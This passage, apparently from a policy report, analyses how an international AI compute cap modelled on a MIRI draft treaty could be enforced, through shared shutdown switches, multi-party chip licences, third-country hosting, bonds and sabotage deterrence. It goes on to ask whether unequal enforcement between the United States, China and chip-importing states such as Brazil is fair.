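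In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues name three arrangements that would get around this veto if the parties set them up in advance.

| Arrangement | Who has control | What stops the chips | What the violator loses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual shutdown switches | The United States and China, each over the other's clusters | One side uses its switch | The clusters, permanently | Untried between states |
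| Multi-party licences | Several states, each with part of the approval | The licence runs out | Use of the chips until the others renew it | Years away in a secure form |
| Hosting in third countries | The host government | The host seizes or destroys the site | The chips and the building | Needs no new technology |

### Shared shutdown switches

Chinese officials could permanently shut off American clusters, and American officials could do the same to Chinese ones. The holder of a switch would decide alone when to use it, so they could act fast enough to interrupt a run of a few days if they learned of it in time.

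Both governments would have good reasons to refuse such a switch. In a crisis over Taiwan, China could turn off the computing that American banks, hospitals and companies use, whether or not anyone had broken the cap. A mistaken shutdown would be irreversible. Fear of the other side acting first could also lead either side to act early. If Washington thought Beijing was about to use its switch, it might remove it, and if Beijing expected the removal, it might use the switch at once. Neither government is likely to accept a switch in a military data centre, where a secret run would be easiest to hide.

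### Licences that several parties must renew

An operating licence instead makes chips stop unless somebody renews it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such licences to temporary passwords. Each one unlocks a fixed amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that a simple "off" signal is not enough, because a chip in an unknown place, shielded and cut off from the internet, would never receive it.

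In Petrie's design, renewal has four steps:

1. The chip generates a new random number, which its owner sends to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns it.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed number of operations to its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance, and at zero the chip stops.

Because the number is new each time, a licence cannot be reused. Petrie would build thousands of copies of this lock into every chip, each controlling a small function the chip needs. Ten thousand copies would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100.

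Several states could each hold part of the signing key, so that none could issue a licence alone. If every licence needed both American and Chinese approval, China could stop American chips from running by refusing to renew their licences, whereas a veto in the council blocks enforcement.

With more key holders, the voting rule matters more. Suppose the United States, China, the Netherlands, South Korea and Brazil each hold a share, and any three can issue a licence. The United States could then keep its chips running with help from the Netherlands and South Korea, which both depend on it for defence. If the rule required four shares, the United States would also need China or Brazil. But any two states could then shut down a third's chips by withholding their shares, so the United States and South Korea could stop China's chips over an unrelated dispute.

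The length of a licence determines how much a violator can still compute after the others stop renewing it. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a broken connection does not halt legitimate work. At the speeds used earlier to calculate breakout time, a one-day licence would let Colossus 2 complete about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 38 times the MIRI draft's limit. Keeping the site below that limit would require a new licence roughly every 38 minutes. Daily licences could stop a run of 10^26 FLOP there only if the key holders discovered the run on the first or second day.

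The technology is not ready for use against a hostile state. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that some existing chips could support licences within a year through changes to their built-in software, but with weaker protection against physical tampering. Scher and colleagues expect that locks able to resist a capable state that feared getting caught would take two to five years to develop. They hope that engineers could then fit the locks to existing chips in another one to two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which calls for licences as part of a "pause button" for AI, also concedes that the hardware is not ready.

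Even if the hardware were secure, governments would worry about what other states might demand in return for renewing a chip's licence. China's export licences for rare earths in 2025 showed how easily officials can use routine paperwork to put pressure on other countries. An expired chip licence would also stop permitted uses, such as running a finished model for a hospital. A more advanced lock might allow those uses to continue by enforcing the cap itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a processor beside each chip that could limit total training compute without restricting other work, though early versions might be less secure and more limited in the rules they could enforce.

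### Data centres in third countries

If American companies kept their largest clusters in, say, Norway, the Norwegian government could confiscate or destroy them when the United States broke the cap or left the treaty. Companies already build very large sites abroad, including the one at Nusajaya in Malaysia.

States have used a similar method with nuclear material. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, which lengthened the time Iran would need to make a bomb. But Iran kept thousands of centrifuges and later used them to build a new stockpile.

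The United States would likewise keep some chips at home. If it moved 99% of its 12 million H100-equivalents abroad, the remaining 120,000 could still finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days. Hosting chips abroad can therefore make the penalty for a violation severe, but it cannot prevent one unless almost every chip leaves the country.

The host would also need to be willing to act. Norway belongs to NATO and relies on American protection, so its threat to seize American property might not be believable. A country hostile to the United States would be more willing, but American companies would not want its spies to be able to reach their models and customers' data. Any host could also be tempted to keep and use the chips.

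### When the supplier makes the lock

The supplier states would also build the locks meant to restrain them. China would fear both that American chips contained a secret way around the lock and that chips sold to China contained a second, hidden lock.

Among other remedies, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that rival states could design the lock together and make each other justify every choice. That would make it harder for one state to hide a subtle weakness in it, as many cryptographers suspect the US National Security Agency did with an American encryption standard.

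States that cannot work together could instead put two security processors on each chip, one from each bloc, and the chip would work only if both authorized it. An American bypass would then be useless, because the Chinese processor would still block the chip. But this would not address the fear of a hidden lock, because each side could use its processor to disable the other's computers and make it look like a fault.

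Aarne and Petrie also propose that each bloc build the tamper-proof cases for the other's chips, because China would have every reason to make a case that Americans could not open. They advise against having each bloc build the other's security processors, because China could design flaws into the licence system that let it restrict American chips in unexpected ways.

Inspectors would also have to check that factories built the approved design. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and imaging about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a factory slipped in 1,000 altered chips, the chance of picking at least one would be:

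1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

The chance that inspectors' sample includes at least one altered chip would be over 99% if 5,000 chips were altered, but only about 10% if 100 were. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so the odds favour the inspectors. However, these figures hold only if inspectors recognise every altered chip they pick and no secret production line exists. Sampling also cannot reveal a flaw in the approved design, which every chip would share.

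Given several years of cooperation, joint design and inspected production could make locks on new chips reasonably trustworthy. But the chips the United States bought before the treaty began have no lock, and fitting one would require American consent and access to every site. Hosting chips abroad avoids this problem, because a host that controls the building does not have to trust the chips' circuits.

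### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In July 2025, a few weeks after the US government again allowed sales of the weakened H20 chip to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the regulators cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their users' location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia strongly denied the allegation. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to pause work on it.

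No public evidence of a back door appeared, but the suspicion had some basis in American politics. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to verify their location. CSIS notes that the draft did not mandate kill switches. The draft did tell American departments to study further mechanisms, possibly including ones that slow a chip down, and to consider requiring them within two years.

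Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so its security complaint served a commercial purpose. Nvidia could not easily answer the complaint, because tests can show what a chip does but can hardly prove that it has no hidden functions. In August, Nvidia's head of security argued publicly that chips should have no back doors or kill switches at all, so the leading maker of AI chips rejected in principle the kind of device that a treaty might require.

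Unlike the alleged back door, a treaty lock would be declared, mutual and open to examination, which should reduce the distrust. But the United States would then be in the position China was in, with a rival's parts inside its most important computers. In 2022 American regulators stopped approving new telecommunications equipment from Huawei on security grounds, so the same government seems unlikely to welcome a Chinese security processor in every AI server.

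Allies have similar worries. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying American F-35 fighters, partly because they feared the US could control the jets through their software. In the 1990s the US government's Clipper chip, which would have given officials access to encrypted communications, caused such a backlash that foreign firms advertised products without it.

### Bonds and hostages

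A party that posts a bond deposits something valuable, such as money, and loses it if it breaks its promise. Like a threat of trade retaliation, a bond deters cheating only if the expected loss exceeds the gain from cheating.

In an invented example, a forbidden training run is worth 100 points to either the United States or China, and each gives the other a switch that can shut down its clusters. The American clusters are worth 140 points to the United States and the Chinese clusters 20 points to China, in line with the sevenfold gap in computing power. Both governments see an 80% chance that cheating would lead to a shutdown. If the United States cheated, it would expect to lose 0.8 × 140 = 112 points, more than the 100 it would gain, so it complies. China would expect to lose only 16 points, so it cheats.

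To deter China, the deposit must be worth at least 100 / 0.8 = 125 points, so China would have to add slightly more than 105 points of other assets, such as gold held in a neutral country. If the chance of a shutdown fell to 50%, each deposit would have to exceed 200 points, and even the American clusters would not be enough.

A country that holds a switch might also be tempted to misuse it. If China shut down the American clusters without cause and the United States responded in kind, China would lose 20 points and the United States 140. A Chinese government that mainly wanted to narrow the gap might accept that trade. The economist Oliver Williamson pointed out in 1983 that a good hostage is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder, because a holder who values it has a reason to keep it. Chips that a switch destroys make better hostages than chips a host can use, but a rival still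 benefits from their loss. China would have more reason to be careful if it could also forfeit its gold for misusing the switch. A neutral tribunal would then have to decide who was at fault.

Iran posted a bond of this kind in 1981, under the agreement that freed the American hostages in Tehran. A Dutch bank held $1 billion of Iranian money to pay Americans who won claims before a tribunal in The Hague, and Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The account paid claimants for years, although Iran stopped refilling it in the 1990s.

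Even a much larger deposit may not deter a government that wants something badly enough. Russia had roughly $300 billion of central bank reserves within reach of Western governments when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Those reserves did not prevent the war, though Russia may not have expected to lose access to them. A president who expected superintelligence to give a permanent lead might give up any deposit for it. Only an arrangement that physically stops the run would help against such a president, so licences would be more useful than hosting if the technology worked.

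### Protective actions

Unlike all of these arrangements, the sabotage and military strikes that the MIRI draft allows as protective actions do not need the supplier state's consent. A party must normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, and it must publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other parties agree in advance not to treat a proper protective action as aggression or retaliate for it.

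Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter describes that right as a response to an armed attack, and many governments reject a wider right to strike first. Their precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The promise not to retaliate would be much harder to keep if Chinese missiles hit a data centre in Texas.

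### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten sabotage even without a treaty. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and moving to physical strikes if those failed. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. To make the standoff safer, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres far from cities and, if relations allow, agreeing on joint off-switches.

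Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the proposal has no clear line that rivals could monitor, and that sabotage might not stop a project for long. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on how hard it is to see how far a rival has got. The LessWrong post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that the threats never settle into a stable equilibrium and so make miscalculation more likely.

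Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They expect governments to be tempted by sabotage whatever theorists recommend, so they think the useful question is how to make that temptation less dangerous. This is a fair answer to critics who would simply prefer a world without threats of sabotage, but it does not show that the threats would work.

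A compute cap would set a clear line, such as 10^24 FLOP, but rivals would still have to detect violations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) therefore considers early agreements against secrecy, such as a ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines. These could support threats of sabotage at first and a coordinated off switch later. Even so, a government is unlikely to confirm a violation and order an attack within hours, so sabotage is better suited to stopping a project that lasts for months.

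### Threatening a nuclear power or its ally

An attack on the United States or China could lead to nuclear war, even though neither the draft's protective actions nor MAIM requires anyone to use nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) summarises research suggesting that the danger of nuclear war restrains both sides. Using nuclear weapons against an opponent that can strike back may be irrational, and some studies find that crises involving nuclear-armed states are more likely to end without violence.

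That restraint could help an attacker who keeps the damage small. An American president might not risk nuclear war over one remote data centre, and China could count on that. Nuclear-armed states sometimes attack each other with conventional weapons, as India and Pakistan did for four days in May 2025. But even sceptics of nuclear threats find them credible when a state is responding to a major direct attack on its territory. Several strikes on American soil could well count as such an attack, and China would have to guess where the threshold was.

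Threats of covert cyberattack are more credible than threats of open strikes because the attacker can deny the attack and the victim can choose not to escalate. But the threat has to be vague, because describing the attack would help the other side prevent it. A government facing a vague threat of delay may protect its data centres better instead of cancelling the project. Against the United States, sabotage is therefore credible mainly as a way to slow a long and visible programme, and open strikes are credible only if Chinese leaders believe the programme threatens China's survival.

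Enforcement against the smaller suppliers depends heavily on whether the United States supports them. If China bombed a data centre in the Netherlands or South Korea, it would be attacking an American treaty ally. If the United States wanted the cap enforced, it could press either government to comply, so bombing would be unnecessary.

Taiwan would be in the most danger, because it has no American defence treaty. A Chinese strike on TSMC's plants would wreck the main source of the world's AI chips and might start a war over the island. The draft forbids protective actions that serve as a pretext for taking territory, but the Executive Council would judge whether a strike was such a pretext after it had happened, and China could veto the finding.

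## Whether unequal enforcement undermines equal obligations

The MIRI draft would hold China and Brazil to the same limit on training runs, but China could veto a finding against its own missile strike, while Brazil would have no veto. Governments that import their chips may ask why they should join a treaty that is easy to enforce against them but very hard to enforce against the two countries that lead it.

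### Three kinds of equality

Parties to a treaty can be equal in the wording of their duties, in their exposure to enforcement and in their power to decide.

Duties are formally equal if the text states them identically for every party. The main rules of the MIRI draft pass this test. No party may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and every party must declare its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents.

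Exposure to enforcement is how much a party stands to lose, in practice, if it breaks the rule. Applying the same wording to every country can make exposure less equal. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. The United States has about 12 million H100-equivalents, so it would face at most one inspection a year for every 600,000. A country with 50,000 could face one for every 2,500, which is 240 times as many in proportion to its chips.

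The draft treaty openly gives its parties unequal power to approve inspections, find violations and change the rules. Its technical body must approve every transfer of AI chips, and either the United States or China can overrule that body, so either could block a shipment to Brazil. The two countries can also amend the treaty without a vote by the other parties. Brazil could recommend amendments, attend a review conference every three years and join the Executive Council's debates if invited. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the treaty can adapt quickly.

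### The same violation in Brazil and the United States

Suppose Brazil and the United States each secretly gather 10,000 H100-equivalents and train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit. At 40% utilisation, each run takes about 15 days. China learns of both runs a month later.

| Consequence | Brazil | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Official finding | The United States and China can agree on one without Brazil | The United States can veto it |
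| New chips | Deliveries stop once the technical body withholds approval | Deliveries continue unless other suppliers impose an embargo |
| Installed chips | The council can order Brazil to give them up | The United States can veto the order |
| Trade | Brazil's two largest single-country export markets can impose sanctions | China can withhold rare earths, at the risk of retaliation |
| Rivals' training | No rival has much reason to respond | China may resume its own training |
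| Military force | An attacker would run little risk of a wider war | An attacker would risk nuclear war |

The United States would not escape consequences, since a shortage of magnets or a resumed race with China could hurt it badly. But anyone who punished it would also suffer serious harm, while two governments could punish Brazil with little harm to themselves.

The less likely a state is to be punished, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. Suppose a training run over the cap is worth 30 points to Brazil and 60 to the United States, which has more researchers to build on the result. Both governments put the chance of punishment at 90% for Brazil and 20% for the United States. A penalty of 34 points would deter Brazil, because 0.9 × 34 is just over 30. The penalty for the United States would have to exceed 300 points, because 0.2 × 300 is 60.

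The other supplier states would be closer to Brazil's position. A Dutch government caught with the same model would have EU and NATO backing, but it would have no veto and would need foreign chips. China imports many of its best chips but would be hard to punish, for much the same reasons as the United States. The sharpest divide is therefore between these two countries and everyone else.

### The charge of discrimination

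The importers' complaint can be set out as an argument:

1. A fair rule must bind all its parties in practice.
2. A rule binds a party only if breaking it has a cost.
3. Supplier states would pay a much lower cost than importers.
4. Therefore a compute cap discriminates against importers, even if its wording is equal.

The importers' argument has a gap. Even if the United States would lose less than they would by breaking the rule, the rule would still bind it as long as it would lose something. To reach their conclusion, the importers must add either that a fair rule binds everyone about equally or that the American loss would be too small to deter cheating. Equal binding is the stricter standard, and few legal systems meet it. The claim about deterrence is plausible if Washington expects cheating to give it a decisive lead.

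The claim about supplier states is true of the United States but mostly false of the Netherlands and South Korea. Taiwan could keep its factories running for a while, but it would risk losing American protection.

A rule can be fair even if it is enforced unfairly. Tax officials catch a cheating employee more easily than the owner of a chain of offshore companies, because employers report wages. Most people would call that unfair but still think that employees owe tax. Similarly, a forbidden training run in Brazil would endanger other countries even if the United States had escaped punishment for its own. States that import chips and comply with the cap can justly complain about unequal enforcement, but it does not excuse those that cheat.

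However, treaties are more conditional than tax law. A citizen cannot stop paying taxes because a neighbour cheats, but a state may suspend its obligations under some treaties after another party's material breach. If everyone knew about an American violation and nobody responded, Brazil could reasonably argue that the cap no longer bound it.

Some countries impose larger penalties on people whom a standard penalty would affect less. Finland bases fines for serious speeding on the driver's income, and in 2023 a wealthy businessman there had to pay 121,000 euros for driving 32 kilometres an hour over the limit. A treaty could do the same by setting a heavier penalty for the United States than for Brazil, but somebody would still have to be able to collect it.

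### Whether an obligation needs a penalty

Many lawyers reject the claim that a rule binds only if breaking it has consequences for the violator. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their agreements. When states fail to, the usual reasons are unclear wording, weak administration, or social and economic changes the government cannot control. Consultation, technical help and more openness would then be better responses than punishment. Their later book, *The New Sovereignty*, describes sanctions as too costly and too difficult to organise to be a reliable tool.

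On this view, a compute cap can be unfair in another way. A country with few officials and poor import records might miss some clusters in the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for declaring them. If penalties worked only against weak states, the treaty could punish Kenya for bad paperwork but not the United States for deliberate cheating. Giving countries like Kenya extra time and outside help would be an easy improvement.

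Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that high compliance proves little, because states choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school board member who backed spending cuts that left her district's orchestras with far fewer rehearsals. She counts about as few mistakes at their concerts as at concerts in a rival district that made no such cuts, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Likewise, states may comply without being threatened because most treaties require little of them beyond what they would have done anyway.

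Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty changes what states would otherwise do. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if cheating brings two periods of renewed high tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

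The historical evidence is mixed on whether deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. The WTO received stronger enforcement powers when its members agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers. The Washington Naval Treaty was ambitious but had no penalties, and the United States was among the parties that broke it. The American aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga each displaced nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, according to Downs and colleagues. Yet the INF Treaty and later cuts in strategic weapons were deep and had little formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues suspect that these cuts looked deeper than they were, because the Soviet political system was collapsing.

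A compute cap at 10^24 FLOP would ban runs that companies already carry out routinely. Fear of superintelligence might make governments want to hold back anyway, but a later American president might not share that fear, so states that import chips would be unwise to rely on American goodwill for decades.

The model also supports treating violators differently, because a penalty must at least offset what the violator gained by cheating, regardless of the harm to others. Downs and colleagues write, "Fairness and justice must take a back seat to the correct disincentive." For a compute cap, however, fairness and deterrence happen to favor the same policy, because a heavier penalty for the United States would both deter it better and make exposure more equal.

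### Enforcement by exclusion

States can enforce law without a police force by shutting out those who break it. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) find this method throughout modern international law and in medieval Iceland, where private people enforced judgments. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can suspend a violator's right to trade in the chemicals it controls. Refusing chips to a country that breaks a compute cap would be another example.

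Exclusion favours powerful states, because the other members lose more when they shut out a country that contributes a lot. Hathaway and Shapiro consider this a problem of fairness, as in Antigua's case against the United States. They also warn that if weak states always lose, they may undermine the rules whenever they can do so safely. But they point out that exclusion did not create the inequality between states, and that a shared treaty can sometimes reduce it.

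Powerful states are also hard to punish under treaties on trade, weapons and the use of force, and a government that refused every such treaty could sign very few. This is a fair reply to part of the importers' complaint about unequal enforcement.

Weaker states may also gain from a cap that the strongest state sometimes breaks. Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk of an AI catastrophe over ten years is 10% without a cap, 2% if everyone keeps it and 6% if everyone except the United States does. Brazil would be safer with the unfair cap than with none. This would change if the lack of rivals made a permanent lead so attractive to Washington that it took enough extra risk to push the figure above 10%. Brazil could also hold out for better terms, since inspectors would want its import records and access to its data centres.

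Neither reply addresses the fact that the United States, the state best able to break a compute cap, would also control much of what the treaty used to punish others. Hathaway and Shapiro's account helps explain why this matters. Exclusion works without the target's cooperation if other states supply the benefit. Brazil, for example, cannot install chips that nobody will sell it. Exclusion works less well if the target must obey an order. A port can tell the crew of an unsafe oil tanker not to sail, but if they sail anyway, somebody has to stop them by force. An order to the United States to cut off its own data centres would likewise depend on its obedience or on force.

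### Dependence on another state's goodwill

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, even without using it. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten, but is still unfree, because the kindness could end at any time. The slave also has to keep the master in a good mood.

This account implies that a state can be harmed well before any shipment is refused. If Washington could veto Brazil's chips for any reason, Brazilian officials might hesitate to accuse an American company of a forbidden run, or to oppose the United States on an unrelated matter, even if Washington never threatened them. American officials would have no similar reason to worry about Brazil.

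Brazil already depends on American chips, so a treaty would not create this problem and might reduce it. Pettit is concerned with whether those subject to a power can control how it is used. If the treaty allowed refusals only after an independent body had found a violation, Brazil would still be weaker than the United States but less at its mercy. The MIRI draft goes part of the way by presuming approval for chip sales between members, but the vetoes let the United States or China ignore that presumption.

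### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Security Council

The text of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) sets unequal obligations. It recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which limits the category to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five may keep their weapons for now but must negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections.

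India refused to join on these terms. After its nuclear tests in 1998, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid". Even so, the NPT has 191 parties by Scher and colleagues' count, and most of those without nuclear weapons have kept their promise not to acquire them. Many cared more about their neighbours' restraint, American protection or help with civilian nuclear power than about equal status.

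The resentment has had consequences, though. The NPT's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed document. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The United Nations Charter forbids every member to use force against another except in a few cases, such as self-defence, but only the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto enforcement, even against themselves. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine, although 11 of the council's 15 members voted for it.

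Smaller countries objected to the Security Council veto when governments negotiated the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945. They accepted it after Tom Connally, an American senator and delegate, tore up a copy of the draft in front of them to show that rejecting the veto would destroy the Charter.

A compute cap that followed the MIRI model would resemble the UN Charter more than the NPT, because states would have the same main duties but unequal power over decisions. Removing the vetoes would make that power more equal, but the United States would still be much harder to punish than Brazil.

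The equal training limit would also have an effect like that of the NPT's 1967 date. Models that predate the treaty could stay in use, however much compute they took to train, but nobody could train new ones on that scale. American and Chinese companies would keep their best models, and a Brazilian company could not lawfully build an equivalent. The draft gives Brazil no right to use those models without their owners' permission. Anyone could still run openly published models, which would make the difference smaller.

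### How American chip controls look from outside

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule, described in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, that formally ranked importing countries in three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips almost freely. Most other countries could each import about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, with further allowances for small orders and approved companies. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could import none. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

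The top tier included the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and CSIS treats chipmaking countries as one of the groups that qualified for it. Poland and the Baltic states, NATO members without a comparable role in the industry, were left in the middle tier. The stated aim was to keep that tier at least a generation behind the most advanced AI. CSIS expected bitterness because forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to win.

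A similar idea returned in early 2026. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) analyses a leaked American draft that would have tied export licences to the size of the order. Buyers of more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had to invest in American AI, and their governments would have had to give security guarantees. Washington withdrew the draft in March. The Chinese analysts see the United States as a gatekeeper that sets the terms on which everyone else may use computing power. They add that American checks inside foreign data centres would make those sites resemble American enclaves.

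Fudan University is in Shanghai and is not neutral on this subject, but it also cites Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official who worried that the worldwide licences were meant as leverage over allies and not for security. China's government made a broader complaint in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed using technological monopolies to hold back other countries. China has its own rare earth controls, however, which suggests that it objects more to American chokepoints than to chokepoints in general.

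Developing countries also worry about access. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in July 2025, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned against letting AI become a privilege of a few countries.

These complaints are about national controls. A treaty that refused chips only to proven violators would be easier to defend, but the same American officials would probably issue the licences, and importers would remember how Washington had used licences before. CSIS thought that middle-tier countries might respond by building a modest AI industry of their own or relying more on open models, many of them Chinese. If they also funded chip production outside the present chokepoints, an unfair cap would gradually become harder to enforce against anyone.

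### Stricter terms for supplier states

The easiest correction is to set the number of inspections by the number of chips each country has. At one visit a year for every 100,000 H100-equivalents, the United States would face about 120 visits, and a country with 50,000 would face one if the treaty set a minimum of one. Scher and colleagues already expect closer monitoring of large data centres that once trained frontier models, most of which are American. They also admit that lighter checks at military sites could make the treaty look unfair.

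The United States has volunteered for inspections before. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear sites to IAEA inspectors, although the NPT would not require it. He wanted to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980 and excluded sites of direct importance to national security. An American government might therefore agree to extra visits at commercial data centres but would resist them at military sites.

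A larger bond, which the United States would forfeit if it cheated, is the only one of these remedies that directly raises the American penalty. It would have to be much larger than Brazil's to deter equally well, so Washington would probably resist it more than the other remedies.

A vote can let importers block a penalty or impose one. The Montreal Protocol is a model for blocking. The committee that runs its fund for developing countries has seven members from richer countries and seven from developing ones. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of each group. The United States accepted this arrangement and has paid into the fund.

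Under a similar rule, the council could not cut off Brazil's chips unless most of its importer members agreed. That would protect Brazil from an arbitrary refusal, though importers might also shield a friend that had cheated. The rule would do less to make a finding against the United States possible, because such a finding would need support from other supplier states that depend on American protection. Letting importers make the finding alone would solve this in theory, but the United States would be very unlikely to sign such a rule.

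**Guaranteed access to chips.** A treaty could turn the presumption that members may buy chips into a right. A supplier could then refuse to sell to a member only after an independent panel had found that the member violated the treaty, and no single government could overrule the panel.

The right would be more useful if a reserve backed it. Since 2019 the IAEA has held up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which eligible countries can buy if political events interrupt their normal supply. Uranium keeps for decades, but chips become outdated within years, so a compute reserve would work better if it offered time on working machines.

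A reserve of 1% of the world's AI computing power would contain about 171,000 H100-equivalents. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, the chips would cost about $5.3 billion, plus buildings and electricity. Replacing them every five years would cost about $1.1 billion a year. The reserve would have to be spread across several countries, with slow links between small groups of chips, because a host that seized all of it could otherwise complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 17 days.

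Guaranteed access to chips would let Brazil report an American violation without fearing for its own supply, though it would not increase the consequences for the United States. It would also reward compliance, provided that suppliers did not offer the same terms to states outside the agreement. When the main nuclear exporters agreed in 2008 to sell civilian nuclear technology to India, which had never joined the NPT, they weakened one of the benefits of membership.

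### Whether the suppliers would agree

The Netherlands and South Korea might well support importers on access and votes, because both buy AI chips designed in the United States and neither has a veto in the MIRI draft. Taiwan would benefit from guaranteed access to machines and software, but could claim it only through a separate agreement.

By guaranteeing access, the United States would mainly give up a bargaining tool, since its companies would be paid for the chips. Its export policies of 2025 and 2026 suggest that the government values that tool highly. It would have more reason to give it up if it urgently needed other countries to sign. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis.

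A crisis could also work against the importers, because frightened governments might accept whatever Washington and Beijing had agreed, as smaller countries accepted the Security Council veto in 1945. Once the treaty was in force, either power could block any amendment. Importers would therefore have the most influence before they signed, and would need their terms ready before the crisis began.
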